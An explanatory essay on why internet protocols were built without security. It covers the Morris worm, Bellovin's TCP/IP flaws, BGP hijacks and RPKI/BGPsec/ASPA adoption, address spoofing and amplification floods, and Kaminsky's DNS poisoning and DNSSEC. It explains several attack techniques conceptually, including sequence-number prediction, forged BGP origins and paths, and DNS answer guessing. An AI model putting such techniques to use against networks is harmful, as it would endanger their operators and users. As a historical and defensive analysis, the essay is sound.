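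Crocker says that the team gave up security to move faster, and that a more secure internet would have spread more slowly in the 1990s. Cerf similarly doubts that people would have adopted a network with early public-key encryption. Neither claim can be tested now, but the designers did make other choices to get something working. In the mid-1970s they considered variable-length addresses, which would have made it much easier to add more addresses later. They chose a fixed length because the routers of the time would have struggled to read variable-length addresses at 1.5 megabits a second. Clark now thinks that variable-length addresses would have served the internet better in the long run.

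Encryption also faced practical obstacles. Clark told SC Magazine that it came in separate, expensive boxes with the algorithm built into the hardware, so everyone would have had to agree on the same algorithm. In Scientific American's 2013 interview *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, Cerf said that he began working with the NSA on a secure version of the internet in 1975, but that the only equipment that could encrypt its packets was classified. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, in what Cerf called a "speculative mathematical paper". He and his colleagues standardised their design in 1978, and he recalls that RSA, a practical unclassified method, arrived just too late.

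The interviewer admits that he did not check the exact order of events. Even if Cerf is right, his dates explain only why the 1978 design had no public-key encryption. The ARPANET did not switch to TCP/IP until 1983, which left several years to add some security. But publishing an algorithm does not immediately lead to a cheap product. In 1989 Steve Bellovin, a researcher at Bell Labs, still thought that authenticating some routing messages would be difficult because there were no inexpensive public-key signatures.

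The evidence that the NSA discouraged the designers from using encryption, as some accounts claim, is weak. In the Scientific American interview, Cerf describes working with the agency and names secrecy as the obstacle. Secrecy kept the agency's equipment out of a public design, whether or not anyone there wanted the internet to be insecure. In an email that Belin reproduces, Cerf says an NSA research group "worked closely with me on packet cryptography". Export controls restricted commercial encryption, but they are not evidence that anyone told the designers of TCP/IP to leave it out.

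Clark describes a less direct influence. He says almost the only people available to advise the designers on security were from the NSA, and the intelligence agencies mostly worried about keeping messages secret between two parties who trusted each other. He thinks this distracted the designers from what became the more common situation, in which people want to communicate but are not sure they can trust each other. If he is right, more encryption in the 1970s would not have solved that problem.

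Woods (2026), in *AI and the Internet with MIT CSAIL Senior Research Scientist David Clark*, reports that Clark and his colleagues rejected an identity mechanism in the IP layer on principle. It would have ended anonymous speech and probably brought national borders, which they wanted to weaken, onto the network. Clark still defends the thinking but says he "would've thought about it more". His regret is mainly about governments. He says that when states find that a system lacks controls they care about, they add their own and "break things in the process".

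Leaving identity out of the network was therefore a deliberate choice. People argued about it in 1972, and Clark would still defend it more than fifty years later. The wish to protect anonymous speech explains why the network did not identify its users, but not why it sent their passwords unencrypted or why gateways accepted routing information from each other without verifying it.

### What the Morris worm exploited

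In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released his worm from a computer at MIT to hide where it came from. He said he had meant to draw attention to security flaws. But the worm could infect the same computer repeatedly, and the extra copies slowed the machine until it was unusable.

The worm exploited weak passwords and flaws in the mail program sendmail and the user-lookup program finger. According to SC Magazine, it also used rsh and rexec, two Unix programs for running commands on another computer.

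Sendmail and finger were applications, so programmers could repair them without changing TCP or IP. Weak passwords were a problem because users chose them and systems accepted them. Encrypting every packet on the network would not have removed any of these weaknesses.

Of the worm's methods of attack, its use of rsh came closest to exploiting a protocol flaw. In the version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, each computer could keep a list of others that it trusted, and users on those machines could use rsh to run commands on it without a password. The computer recognised trusted machines by their IP addresses, which a sender can forge. But a worm already running on a trusted machine sends requests from that machine's real address, so verifying addresses would not have stopped it.

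The protocols contributed to the worm's spread only by letting almost any computer contact any other, which was the purpose of the internet.

Morris knew about the protocol flaw as well. In February 1985, at Bell Labs, he had written *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software* (Morris, 1985), which explained how someone on a distant, untrusted computer could pose as a trusted one. In November 1988 a Bell Labs employee posted *Morris Tech Report* (dmr, 1988) to an online discussion group, recommending the 1985 report to anyone interested in the author's "earlier works".

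### Bellovin's list

Bellovin's *Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite*, published in April 1989, systematically set out flaws that existed in the protocols "regardless of the correctness of any implementations". It explicitly excluded the kind of bug that the worm had used. The paper appeared a few months after the worm but was not a response to it. Bellovin had largely finished it when the worm spread, according to his 2004 retrospective, *A Look Back at “Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite”*. A series of accidents on Bell Labs' own network had worried him. In one, somebody plugged a new workstation into the wrong cable and it gave itself the address of the main gateway. He reasoned that someone could do on purpose anything that could happen by accident.

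His first example was the attack that Morris had found, in which a forger predicts the number that a client must send back to a server at the start of a TCP connection. The attacker first connects to the server under his own address to see its current number. He then opens a second connection with a trusted computer's address on the packets. The server sends its new number to the trusted computer, so the attacker never sees it, but if he can predict it, he can send the correct reply. The server then accepts his commands. He also has to keep the trusted computer from rejecting the connection, either by flooding it with connection requests or by waiting until it is switched off for maintenance.

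Predicting the number was easy on Berkeley systems, because it went up by a fixed amount every second and by half that amount with each new connection. The TCP standard required a much faster counter, at about 250,000 steps a second, which would have made the attack harder but, by Bellovin's calculation, would not have prevented it. An attacker who can estimate the timing to within 10 milliseconds has 250,000 × 0.01 = 2,500 numbers to choose from. At five seconds per attempt, he can make 1,500 attempts in a little over two hours, for about a 45% chance of success. In a full day he can make 17,280 attempts and is almost certain to get in.

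The paper goes on to other ways of misleading a computer about where packets come from or where they should go. They include:

| Weakness | What an attacker could do | Defence that Bellovin discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Source routing, an IP option that lets a sender choose a packet's path | Use a trusted computer's address and still receive the replies | Refuse logins without a password when packets use this option |
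| Routing messages on local networks, which computers typically accepted unchecked | Draw another computer's traffic to his own machine, copy the passwords and pass it on | Filter packets at the gateway and reject suspicious routes |
| Routing messages between autonomous systems, under a predecessor of BGP | Claim to reach a network whose real gateway is down | Allow such gateways only on the same network as the central ones |
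| Redirect messages, which tell a computer about a better route | Send its traffic through a gateway that he controls | Apply the change only to the connection concerned |

Other specialists criticised the paper for mixing official standards with Berkeley's own software. Bellovin thought some of the criticism was fair. Relying on addresses to identify users was Berkeley's idea, and no official standard had approved it. TCP's designers had never promised that the starting numbers would be hard to guess, so the people who built a login system on them were partly at fault. Bellovin had heard that even analysts in the classified world had examined the numbers and wrongly decided that such attacks were not feasible.

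Bellovin focused on protocols because, he wrote, bugs come and go, while a protocol flaw is very hard to fix without losing compatibility with systems already in use. But his first example was easier to fix. Each computer chooses its own starting numbers, so a manufacturer could make them unpredictable without changes to any other computer. Bellovin suggested generating them with DES, which took about 2.3 milliseconds even on a slow machine of the time.

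Manufacturers still took years to act. Network World reports that they generally tried to fix the flaw only after a well-publicised attack in 1994, nine years after Morris described it. They had little reason to hurry until somebody exploited it in public. Lock-in cannot explain the delay, since no manufacturer had to wait for the others. Attacks on routing took even longer to appear. For years Bellovin said that they were the only attacks in his paper that nobody had seen in the wild, but by 2004 that was no longer true.

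## Routing: networks that believe each other's announcements

An attack on routing doesn't need a software bug, because networks take each other's BGP announcements on trust.

Each announcement carries a path, which lists the numbers of the networks it has passed through, latest first. If network 30 announces a block of addresses to network 20, and 20 passes the announcement to 10, then 10's neighbours receive the path "10 20 30" and can send traffic for that block to 10.

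A network often learns of several paths to the same block of addresses. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, describe how it usually chooses. It prefers a route through a customer, which pays it, to one through a peer, with which it exchanges traffic for free. Its last choice is a route through a provider, which it has to pay. If two routes tie, it takes the shorter one. It then announces the routes it learned from customers to all its neighbors, but announces other routes only to its customers, to avoid carrying traffic that nobody pays it for.

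Routers apply these preferences only when comparing routes to the same block. When one block lies inside another, a router uses the route to the smaller block for any address in it, however long or expensive the path. Engineers write a block's size as the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, so a /22 leaves 10 bits free and contains 2¹⁰ = 1,024 addresses, while a /24 contains 256. A route to a /24 therefore takes priority over a route to the /22 that contains it. This lets a company move one office's addresses to a different provider without disturbing the rest, but it also lets a hijacker announce a small part of someone else's block without having to offer a cheaper or shorter route.

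### YouTube, February 2008

In February 2008 Pakistan's government ordered the country's internet providers to block YouTube. Pakistan Telecom gave YouTube's addresses to its own machines so that customers looking for YouTube would reach those machines, as Bellovin explained that day in a blog post, *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* (2008). The obvious method would have been to filter out traffic to YouTube's addresses.

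RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*, an analysis by the address registry for Europe and the Middle East, reconstructs what happened next. YouTube was announcing a /22, a block of 1,024 addresses, and the website's three addresses all lay in the same quarter of it. At 18:47 UTC on February 24, Pakistan Telecom announced that quarter as a /24, a block of 256 addresses. Its provider, PCCW Global, passed the announcement on, and it reached its widest spread within two minutes. Networks around the world now had a more specific route to those 256 addresses than YouTube's own, so they sent the traffic to Pakistan.

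YouTube responded after 80 minutes, at 20:07, by announcing the same /24, which made the two routes equally specific. Routers then chose between them partly by path length, and some kept sending traffic to Pakistan Telecom. Eleven minutes later YouTube split the /24 into two /25s of 128 addresses each. Every router that received these sent its traffic to YouTube, but many networks ignore blocks smaller than a /24. Of the networks that report their routes to RIPE NCC, 105 had YouTube's /24 and only 21 had the /25. A victim therefore has limited ability to recover traffic by announcing smaller blocks. The hijack ended at 21:01, when PCCW withdrew the false route.

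PCCW could have prevented the YouTube hijack with tools available in 2008. A provider can find out which addresses its customer holds and refuse announcements for any others, and RIPE NCC already ran a registry that operators could use to set up such filters. CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube* reports that PCCW did not validate the announcement.

A similar incident occurred in June 2026, during a temporary ban on Telegram in India. LatestLY's *What Is BGP Hijacking?* reports that Reliance Communications, an Indian telecom company, announced routes for Telegram's addresses and disrupted the service abroad. Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, called it sabotage, while some network specialists thought it might be a configuration mistake, which would produce the same BGP messages.

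### What a signed record proves

In 2000, researchers at BBN, the firm that had built the ARPANET's packet switches, published a design called Secure BGP (S-BGP). The holder of an address block would sign a statement naming the network authorized to announce it. Each network along the path would sign the announcement before passing it on. A router could check all the signatures to verify that the announcement had started at an authorized network and had travelled along the path it listed.

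A route leak occurs when a network passes on an announcement that it should not have. Suppose a company buys connections from two providers and mistakenly tells one of them about routes it learned from the other. Traffic between the two providers may then flow through the company's small connection. S-BGP would not catch the leak because all the signatures would be genuine.

Operators did not adopt S-BGP, and engineers later developed its two parts separately. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) covers the start of the path. The five regional registries that allocate addresses vouch for signed records called Route Origin Authorizations (ROAs). Each ROA lists an address block, the number of the network that may announce it, and the smallest part of the block that the network may announce separately.

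A network that filters compares incoming announcements with these records. As Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* explains, an announcement that matches a record is valid, and one that conflicts with the records is invalid, so the network drops it. If no record exists, the network accepts the announcement as it would have before RPKI. RPKI doesn't change BGP's messages or require routers to do cryptography while they exchange routes, so it is much easier to add than S-BGP.

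A signed record for YouTube's /22 would have made Pakistan Telecom's announcement invalid, because the path ended in the wrong network number. But a record only proves that the address holder authorised the network whose number ends the path. It doesn't prove that the announcement came from that network, and a forger can write that number into the path.

Kentik's *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor* describes how an attacker did this on August 28, 2026, to Softaculous, which sells software to web-hosting firms. Softaculous kept its update server at Hetzner, a German hosting provider, which announced the server's addresses as part of a /16 of 65,536 addresses. The attacker announced a /24 inside that block and put Hetzner's network number at the end of the path. Hetzner's signed record allowed it to announce pieces of any size down to a /24, so the forged route counted as valid,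 and there was no genuine /24 route to compete with it.

The attacker could now pass the check a certificate authority makes before issuing a certificate. With a genuine certificate for Softaculous's domains, he sent a malicious update to what the company called a "small number of installations". If Hetzner's record had allowed only the /16, the false /24 would have been invalid. The attacker could still have announced the whole /16, but his route would have competed with Hetzner's own.

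In a longer campaign against Chinese networks, hijackers took address space by two different methods. According to BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026), two networks announced 13 /24 address blocks belonging to China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom between June 10 and July 7, mostly in short bursts that lasted a median of five and a half minutes. None of the 13 blocks had a signed record, so filtering based on such records could not help.

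From July 19, the announcements ended in a real carrier's network number, with one of the hijackers' networks inserted further along the path as if it were the carrier's provider. These announcements covered six blocks with about 1.44 million addresses on the first day, and 1,294 blocks on August 1. RPKI does not check that part of the path. The investigators at first searched only for false origins, so they missed these announcements and concluded that the campaign had ended on July 7. It ran until October 14.

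### Signing the whole path

BGPsec, standardised in 2017, is based on the second part of S-BGP. Each network signs the path so far together with the number of the neighbour that will receive it, so nobody can insert or remove a network unnoticed. Like S-BGP, it does not stop route leaks. If any network on the path does not use BGPsec, the announcement continues as ordinary BGP, without the signatures or the protection they provide.

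Lychev and colleagues simulated how well such a system would work while only some networks used it. They used a September 2012 map of 39,056 networks and assumed that RPKI was already stopping false origins. In each attack, a network falsely claimed to be directly connected to its victim. They calculated the average share of other networks that would still use a genuine route, across every possible pair of attacker and victim.

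With RPKI alone, the answer was at least 60%. RPKI does not detect this attack, but it forces the attacker to leave the victim's number at the end of the path. This makes the false path one step longer than if the attacker had posed as the victim, and many networks prefer shorter paths.

How much path signing could add depended on what networks did when a signed route was longer or more expensive than an unsigned one. The researchers worked out the best possible result for any set of adopters, and compared it with a survey of 100 network operators:

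| How a network ranks security | Highest possible share using a genuine route | Operators who would choose this |
|---|---|---|
| Above both price and path length | about 100% | 10 |
| Below price but above path length | 89% | 20 |
| Below both | 75% | 41 |

The other 29 operators did not answer. Under the most popular ranking, path signing could protect at most 15% more networks than RPKI already did, even if every network adopted it. When half of all networks adopted it, including the largest carriers, it protected about 24% more if those networks put security first. The gains under the other two rankings were small. When only the 13 biggest carriers and their customers at the edge of the internet adopted it (about a fifth of all networks), the improvement was below 0.2% if they ranked security lower.

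In one example, a web-hosting company buys its connection from the carrier Level 3 and has a fully signed, direct route to it. An attacker uses ordinary BGP to claim that it is Level 3's neighbour, and the claim reaches the hosting company through a peer. The false route is unsigned and four steps long, but the hosting company switches to it because sending traffic to a peer is free, while Level 3 charges for it. The company can't reject all unsigned routes, because it would lose contact with every network that hasn't adopted route signing.

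Adopting path signing can even harm other networks. In another example, a Polish provider uses a genuine route of three steps and ignores a false one of five. Its upstream provider then adopts path signing and switches to a longer, signed route. This lengthens the Polish provider's genuine route to six steps, so it chooses the false one.

These results come from a simplified model of how networks choose routes and a map that missed many connections between peers. The researchers added more than 550,000 possible connections to the map and found much the same pattern. Their conclusion depends more on the survey, because path signing worked well in the simulations when operators put security first.

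RPKI benefits early adopters more. Once an address holder publishes a record, every network that filters protects it, even if the networks in between do nothing. As soon as a network starts filtering, it rejects false origins for every address block that has a record. When a large carrier filters, its customers benefit without having to do anything. The first network to adopt still gains little, because records and filters are useless without each other, but the benefit grows with each new adopter and does not require an unbroken chain of them.

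Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), a newer kind of record, extends this approach to paths. A network publishes a signed list of its providers in RPKI, and other networks can check whether each step in a path fits the lists. If China Unicom had published a list, a network that checked it could have rejected the paths in which the hijacker appeared as China Unicom's provider. Networks can also use the lists to detect many route leaks, because a customer that passes routes between its providers appears between them in the path, where no customer should be.

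ASPA proves that a relationship exists, but not that the provider carried the announcement. A forger can get around it by including one of the victim's real providers in the path, as Herdes, Walters and Zhang of the network company Cloudflare point out in *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs*. They were investigating a series of hijacks from April 2026, and knew that one of the forged paths was false because it included Cloudflare's own number.

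The hijacker had left his own network's number out of the paths. BGP routers can already catch this, because a router knows which network is on the other end of a connection and can check that that network's number comes first in the path. Gcore, the company that accepted the false routes, appears to have skipped the check.

### Signing has outpaced filtering

Two figures measure RPKI's progress: the share of routes with a matching signed record and the share of networks that reject invalid routes.

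APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 60.3% of IPv4 routes worldwide were valid in February 2026, about six percentage points more than a year earlier. Another 37.7% had no record, and 2% were invalid. Gorman's presentation *Routing Security Update* cites a monitor run by NIST, the US standards institute, which showed between 61 and 66% valid as of April 1, depending on the version of IP. Ipregistry, using a different count, cites July figures of about 66% for IPv4 and 74% for IPv6.

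The rates behind these averages vary widely by region. In February, 92.4% of IPv4 routes in South East Asia were valid but only 31% of those in East Asia, mainly because China and South Korea had signed so few. Then China's national registry began publishing records for the big carriers. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* reports that the country's coverage rose from 4% in April to 81% in July 2026, which raised coverage in the Asia-Pacific region from 55% to 77%.

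Filtering is much less common. APNIC tests from many vantage points whether a network rejects invalid routes, and in February only 26.6% were behind one that did. APNIC also gives the figures by registry region:

| Region | Vantage points behind filtering |
|---|---|
| North America (ARIN) | 61.3% |
| Europe and the Middle East (RIPE NCC) | 35.3% |
| Africa (AFRINIC) | 27.4% |
| Latin America (LACNIC) | 13.9% |
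| Asia-Pacific (APNIC) | 13.2% |

Kentik's findings are more encouraging: invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many large carriers refuse to pass them on. This is hard to reconcile with APNIC's 26.6%, but Kentik tracks how far announcements spread between networks, while APNIC tests what happens at individual vantage points.

According to APNIC, operators sign before they filter because publishing a signed record carries little risk and the tools are good. Filtering can cut off a genuine network whose record is wrong, and many records are wrong. In February the most common fault in invalid IPv4 routes was a mismatch between the network's number and the number in the record, which APNIC treats mainly as a problem of poor record-keeping. Signing can also cause outages, and Kentik recounts that an error in a new record for North Korea's four address blocks took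 the whole country offline.

Some evidence suggests that RPKI is reducing hijacks. CNews' *Curator зафиксировал аномальный рост числа глобальных BGP-инцидентов* (2026) reports that Curator, a security company, counted 38.2% fewer networks carrying out hijacks in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before. The number of networks responsible for route leaks, which RPKI's origin records do not prevent, fell by only 6.4%. We would expect this difference if RPKI were reducing hijacks, but it comes from one vendor's count over a single year.

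Few networks have started to use ASPA. *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (APNIC, 2026) shows that the number of networks with provider lists rose from 87 to 556 during 2025. The *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) counted 77,952 networks in February, so about 0.7% had provider lists.

### What governments have required

American regulators have proposed requiring broadband providers to report on their routing security, but not to filter announcements. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) published the proposed rule, *Reporting on Border Gateway Protocol Risk Mitigation Progress; Secure Internet Routing*, in June 2024. Each provider would write a confidential plan for improving its routing security. SecurityWeek reported that the nine largest would file their plans with the FCC and publish their progress on RPKI every quarter, while smaller providers would show their plans only on request.

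Providers asked the FCC to proceed cautiously or drop the idea, according to Communications Daily's *ISPs* (2024). An earlier message to a mailing list for routing-security engineers, *FCC* (2024), warned that regulating BGP security could have "a catastrophic impact on the Internet". The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecoms, supported narrow reporting rules. It blamed "misaligned incentives" for the low number of signed records, according to Friedman's *NTIA calls for risk-based approach for FCC proposed rules* (2024).

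The FCC does not appear to have issued a final rule by late 2026. It has moved away from cybersecurity mandates in general. In November 2025 it withdrew a separate ruling on telecom security, along with proposed requirements that it called ineffective.

The European Union imposes a broader but vaguer duty. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 requires important network operators to manage security risks. Rules that the European Commission adopted in October 2024 require cloud, DNS and similar companies to follow best practice in routing security, but leave them some room to decide what that is.

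### How much of the delay came from the design

BGP's design made false announcements easy, but it explains only part of the delay in stopping them. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025), which compares AI safety training with internet security, argues that the only alternative to an expensive redesign is a secure layer on top. RPKI is a third option, a set of records kept beside the old protocol that operators can use without changing any BGP messages. Some of the worst incidents could have been prevented even without RPKI. PCCW could have filtered its customer's announcements in 2008, and Gcore could have checked the first number in the path in 2026.

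Cost and weak incentives probably account for most of the delay in addressing false origins. A network pays for its own filtering and takes the blame if it cuts off a customer, while much of the benefit goes to others. China's experience supports this. Its registry increased the number of published entries from 2,336 to 95,535 in under four months, once someone in a position to make the change decided to do so. That would have been impossible if BGP itself were the obstacle.

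The same speed helps explain why some operators worry about who controls the keys. A registry can also publish a record stating that no network may announce a block of addresses, and every network that filters will then reject routes to that block. A government that can order the registry to publish such a record could take a network offline. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much delay it caused.

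Liability is a weaker explanation for today's gap. For years ARIN, the North American registry, asked networks to indemnify it before using its signed records, and some company lawyers objected. Yet North America now has by far the highest rate of filtering.

The original design is more to blame for insecure paths. Each network learns routes from its neighbours and sees only what they pass on, so proving a whole path requires every network along it to cooperate. Money matters here too. Lychev and colleagues found large gains at 50% adoption when networks put security first, but only 10 of the 100 operators in the survey said they would.

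## Forged addresses and forged names: why few pay for protection that helps others

Signing BGP paths requires cooperation from networks all along the route, but a network can stop its own customers from forging source addresses without anyone's help. Engineers published the method more than 25 years ago, and it requires no change to IP. Yet about a quarter of the networks that volunteers test still let forged packets out.

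Forged DNS answers are a different problem. Two groups must act to prevent them, and neither gains much until the other has acted.

### Reflection and amplification

Because IP does not check source addresses, an attacker can make other people's servers flood a victim with traffic. The attacker sends the servers requests with the victim's address as the source, so they send their replies to the victim.

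Suppose the attacker sends a 60-byte query to a DNS resolver that answers strangers, and the answer is 3,000 bytes. The victim receives 50 times as many bytes as the attacker sent, a ratio called the amplification factor. If the attacker spreads such queries over thousands of resolvers from a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, the victim receives 50 gigabits per second. The victim sees only the resolvers' addresses, so the packets don't reveal the attacker's.

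TCP's opening exchange of numbers mostly prevents this, but DNS normally uses the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), which has no such exchange. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, describes the same attack using CLDAP, a protocol for looking up entries in company directories. CLDAP answers can be tens to hundreds of times longer than the questions.

### Filtering at the source

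In 2000 Paul Ferguson and Daniel Senie set out the standard defence in RFC 2827. An internet provider knows which addresses it has given each customer, so its router can drop any packet from that customer with a different source address. This filtering has to happen near the sender, because a carrier in the middle of the internet handles packets from thousands of networks and usually cannot tell which source addresses are genuine.

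Many routers can filter out forged packets automatically by checking whether they would use the same link to send traffic back to the source address. But a company with two providers may receive traffic through one and send it through the other, and the check can drop genuine packets. Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, calculated in 2019 that 38% of all networks were at the edge of the internet and had only one provider, so the check should be safe for them. Of the 438 such networks in their data, 21.5% still let out at least some forged packets.

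The bigger difficulty is that filtering stops a provider's customers from attacking others but, according to CAIDA's *Spoofer* project page, does not stop the provider from receiving forged packets. Luckie and colleagues call the failure to filter a negative externality, because a network saves money by not filtering while the victims of attacks are harmed.

Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore made this kind of problem central to the economics of information security. They argued that systems tend to fail when the people who guard them don't suffer from the failure. Bucknall and colleagues quote their conclusion that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design".

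Incentives are only part of the explanation. A network can also protect itself by filtering incoming traffic, dropping packets that arrive from outside with source addresses from inside. Yet Luckie and colleagues found that at least two thirds of the networks they tested did not do this, a higher proportion than failed to filter outgoing packets. If operators acted only from self-interest, more of them would filter incoming packets than outgoing ones. Lack of time and knowledge probably matters too, and Luckie and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 84 operators that found both.

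### What the Spoofer project has measured

CAIDA, a research centre at the University of California, San Diego, runs the Spoofer project, which has measured since 2005 whether networks filter packets with forged source addresses. Volunteers install a program that sends such packets to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, no network along the way filtered them. Many home routers rewrite source addresses, which can hide a provider's failure to filter, so the project also reports results that exclude tests run from behind such routers.

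The proportion of networks that allow forgery has hardly changed. A project report published by the Internet Society (2013) put it at about 25%. Luckie and colleagues found 25.2% for IPv4 in the year to August 2019. The latest yearly count in CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* appears to show that 202 of 777 IPv4 networks, or 26%, let out at least some forged packets. These samples are not random, because volunteers choose where to run the test, but they show no sign of progress. An attacker doesn't need many such networks, because he can rent a server on one of them.

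The project tried several ways of persuading operators to filter. Between 2016 and 2018 it sent 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. After the emails stopped, networks kept fixing the problem at the same rate, so Luckie and colleagues concluded that the emails had no measurable effect.

Every month, CAIDA also publicly names networks that fail its spoofing test. Its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Jul 2025* (2025), which covers the United States and Canada, lists no improvements for that month. One network on the list had first failed the test in August 2016.

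Public promises have not worked much better. The Internet Society runs a voluntary code called MANRS, and 159 of its 205 participants had promised to filter out forged addresses. In tests probably run by a member's own staff, 11% of member networks failed. In tests more likely run by visitors, 25% failed, compared with 22% of networks in general. The US National Science Foundation asked universities to deal with forged addresses when they applied for network grants, also without visible effect, although this comparison involved only 22 awards.

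Luckie and colleagues think the only likely remedy for the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn filtering on by default. Some operators who believed they filtered had gaps they didn't know about, because new equipment can introduce them. The researchers even found such gaps on the temporary wireless networks at internet engineers' conferences, where the organisers would start filtering after a private warning, then forget to at the next meeting a few months later.

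### The largest floods

Source-address filtering would not have stopped the largest recent attacks. In the last quarter of 2025, Cloudflare recorded a flood that peaked at 31.4 terabits per second, according to PC Gamer's *'An unprecedented bombardment'* (2026). Cloudflare called it the largest attack yet disclosed publicly and attributed it to Aisuru/Kimwolf, a botnet of hijacked devices. Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* describes an earlier record of 29.7 terabits per second. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, but the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* also puts some of them at approximately 30 terabits per second.

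Attackers who control enough devices don't need amplification. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) estimated that Aisuru had infected between one and four million devices. If three million devices took part in an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, each would have to send only about 10 megabits per second, which many home connections can do.

Netscout, another security company, says that Aisuru's attack traffic does not carry forged addresses. The malicious code lacks the device privileges needed to forge them, and most of the devices are on broadband networks that filter out forged addresses by default. This supports the argument for defaults but also shows the limits of filtering, since the floods were just as large with genuine addresses.

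Cloudflare has published counts of very large attacks for 2026 but no new record. It blocked 130 attacks above 1 terabit per second in the first quarter and 805 in the second. Cloudflare (2026) counts 251 in the third quarter and suggests that the drop may reflect police action against four botnets. According to Krebs on Security (2026), that operation took place in March, and the botnets had compromised more than three million devices. But the number of very large attacks rose sixfold in the next quarter, so the police action is at best a partial explanation.

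Nobody seems to have reliably counted how many attacks, large and small, use forged addresses. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that Netscout found 64.4% of attacks in the first half of 2026 went straight to the target. That leaves about 36% for reflection and amplification, which depend on forgery. Cloudflare's figures are much lower. In the third quarter, DNS amplification made up 3.4% of the attacks on its network, and CLDAP, which had surged in the spring, made up only 0.05%.

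Both sets of figures need careful reading. Cloudflare's report on the first half of the year describes a shift from botnets to reflection, but much of its evidence is a rise in DNS floods, which it defines as requests that botnets send directly to a victim's name servers. Radware's *Was it Aisuru?* points out that traffic sent straight to the target can also carry forged addresses.

So the lack of source checking still makes some attacks possible and others harder to trace, but it does not explain the record-setting attacks. Those depend on insecure devices and on the more basic fact that IP lets anyone send packets to anyone, whether or not the recipient wants them.

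Victims mostly protect themselves by paying a large company to absorb the flood. Cloudflare says its network can handle 500 terabits per second, a capacity few website owners could build themselves. Luckie and colleagues observe that such companies earn money from attacks. They also relay a secondhand anecdote in which US officials planned to require filtering from cloud providers that serve the government, until the providers objected that it was "too hard to implement". Some of those providers sell protection against floods, which gives them a conflict of interest.

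### Guessing a DNS answer

Forgers can also use false source addresses to impersonate a name server. In the original DNS, a forger had to reply before the real server did and guess the 16-bit number in the resolver's question. If he could deliver 100 different guesses in that time, his chance of success was 100 in 65,536, or about 1 in 655.

This seemed tolerable because an attacker could not try often. If the genuine answer arrived first, the resolver stored it and didn't query again until it expired. With one attempt a day, an attacker would need almost two years on average to succeed.

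In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to remove the wait. The forger asks the resolver for a name that doesn't exist, such as 1.bank.com. If the real reply arrives before his forged one, he asks for 2.bank.com, which the resolver hasn't stored either, so he can try again immediately. His forged replies refer the resolver to the bank's name server and supply a false address for that server. Once the resolver accepts one, it will send him its queries for every name in the bank's domain.

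Software makers released a joint patch in July 2008. Resolvers now send each question from a randomly chosen port, which is another 16-bit number, and accept an answer only if it returns to the same port. The forger must guess both numbers, and there are 65,536 × 65,536, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. The real figure is a little lower because some ports are reserved. With 100 guesses per race and ten races a second, the averages are:

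| | Combinations | Races needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Kaminsky, one race a day | 65,536 | 655 | 1.8 years |
| Kaminsky's method | 65,536 | 655 | about 1 minute |
| Kaminsky's method after the patch | 4.3 billion | 43 million | 50 days |

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wrote his own DNS software, had already used random ports for years. The change was easy to adopt because each resolver's operator could make it alone and protect their own users immediately. Filtering forged source addresses everywhere would also have stopped the attack, but an operator could not make other networks do that.

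### How DNSSEC signs answers

The patch makes guessing impractical, but it does nothing against someone who can read the question on its way and copy both numbers. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) deal with both kinds of forger by signing the answers. For a bank with a name ending in .com, it works like this:

1. The bank creates a key pair, signs its DNS records and publishes the signatures with its public key.
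2. The operator of .com publishes a fingerprint of the bank's key (a short number calculated from it) and signs the fingerprint.
3. The operator of the root, the top of the directory, does the same for .com's key.
4. The resolver already has the root's public key. It uses this to check .com's key, then .com's key to check the bank's, then the bank's key to check the address.

A resolver that does this is said to validate. If a signature is wrong, the resolver returns an error instead of an address. A forger cannot evade the check by omitting the signatures, because .com's signed records show whether the bank's domain should have them. DNSSEC does not encrypt anything, so an eavesdropper can still read the question.

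Engineers first specified DNSSEC in 1997, but the early design did not work on a large scale. Under a 1999 revision, whenever .com changed its key, its operator would have had to re-sign the key of every secured name under .com and send each owner the new signature. A 2005 rewrite introduced the fingerprints in step 2, and Bucknall and colleagues date DNSSEC's introduction to that year. The root had no signature until July 2010, so before then a resolver's operator had to obtain trusted keys for separate parts of the directory.

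*Security Protocol Failures*, an article in the IETF Journal, argues that internet security protocols fail mainly for economic and practical reasons. That seems right for DNSSEC after 2010, but much of the delay before then was technical.

Signing is still rare. Bucknall and colleagues report single-digit adoption, which they blame partly on collective action problems. Validation is more common. In the mid-2020s, APNIC found that roughly a third of the world's users used resolvers that validate.

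DNSSEC protects a lookup only if the name is signed and the user's resolver checks the signature. If 5% of names are signed, a third of users have resolvers that validate, and the two are unrelated, the chance that DNSSEC protects a random user looking up a random name is about 1.7%.

Both sides also take a risk. In January 2012, NASA made a mistake while changing its keys, and Comcast, an American internet provider that had just started validating for all its customers, could not give them the address of nasa.gov. Other providers' customers could still reach the site, so some people blamed Comcast for blocking it.

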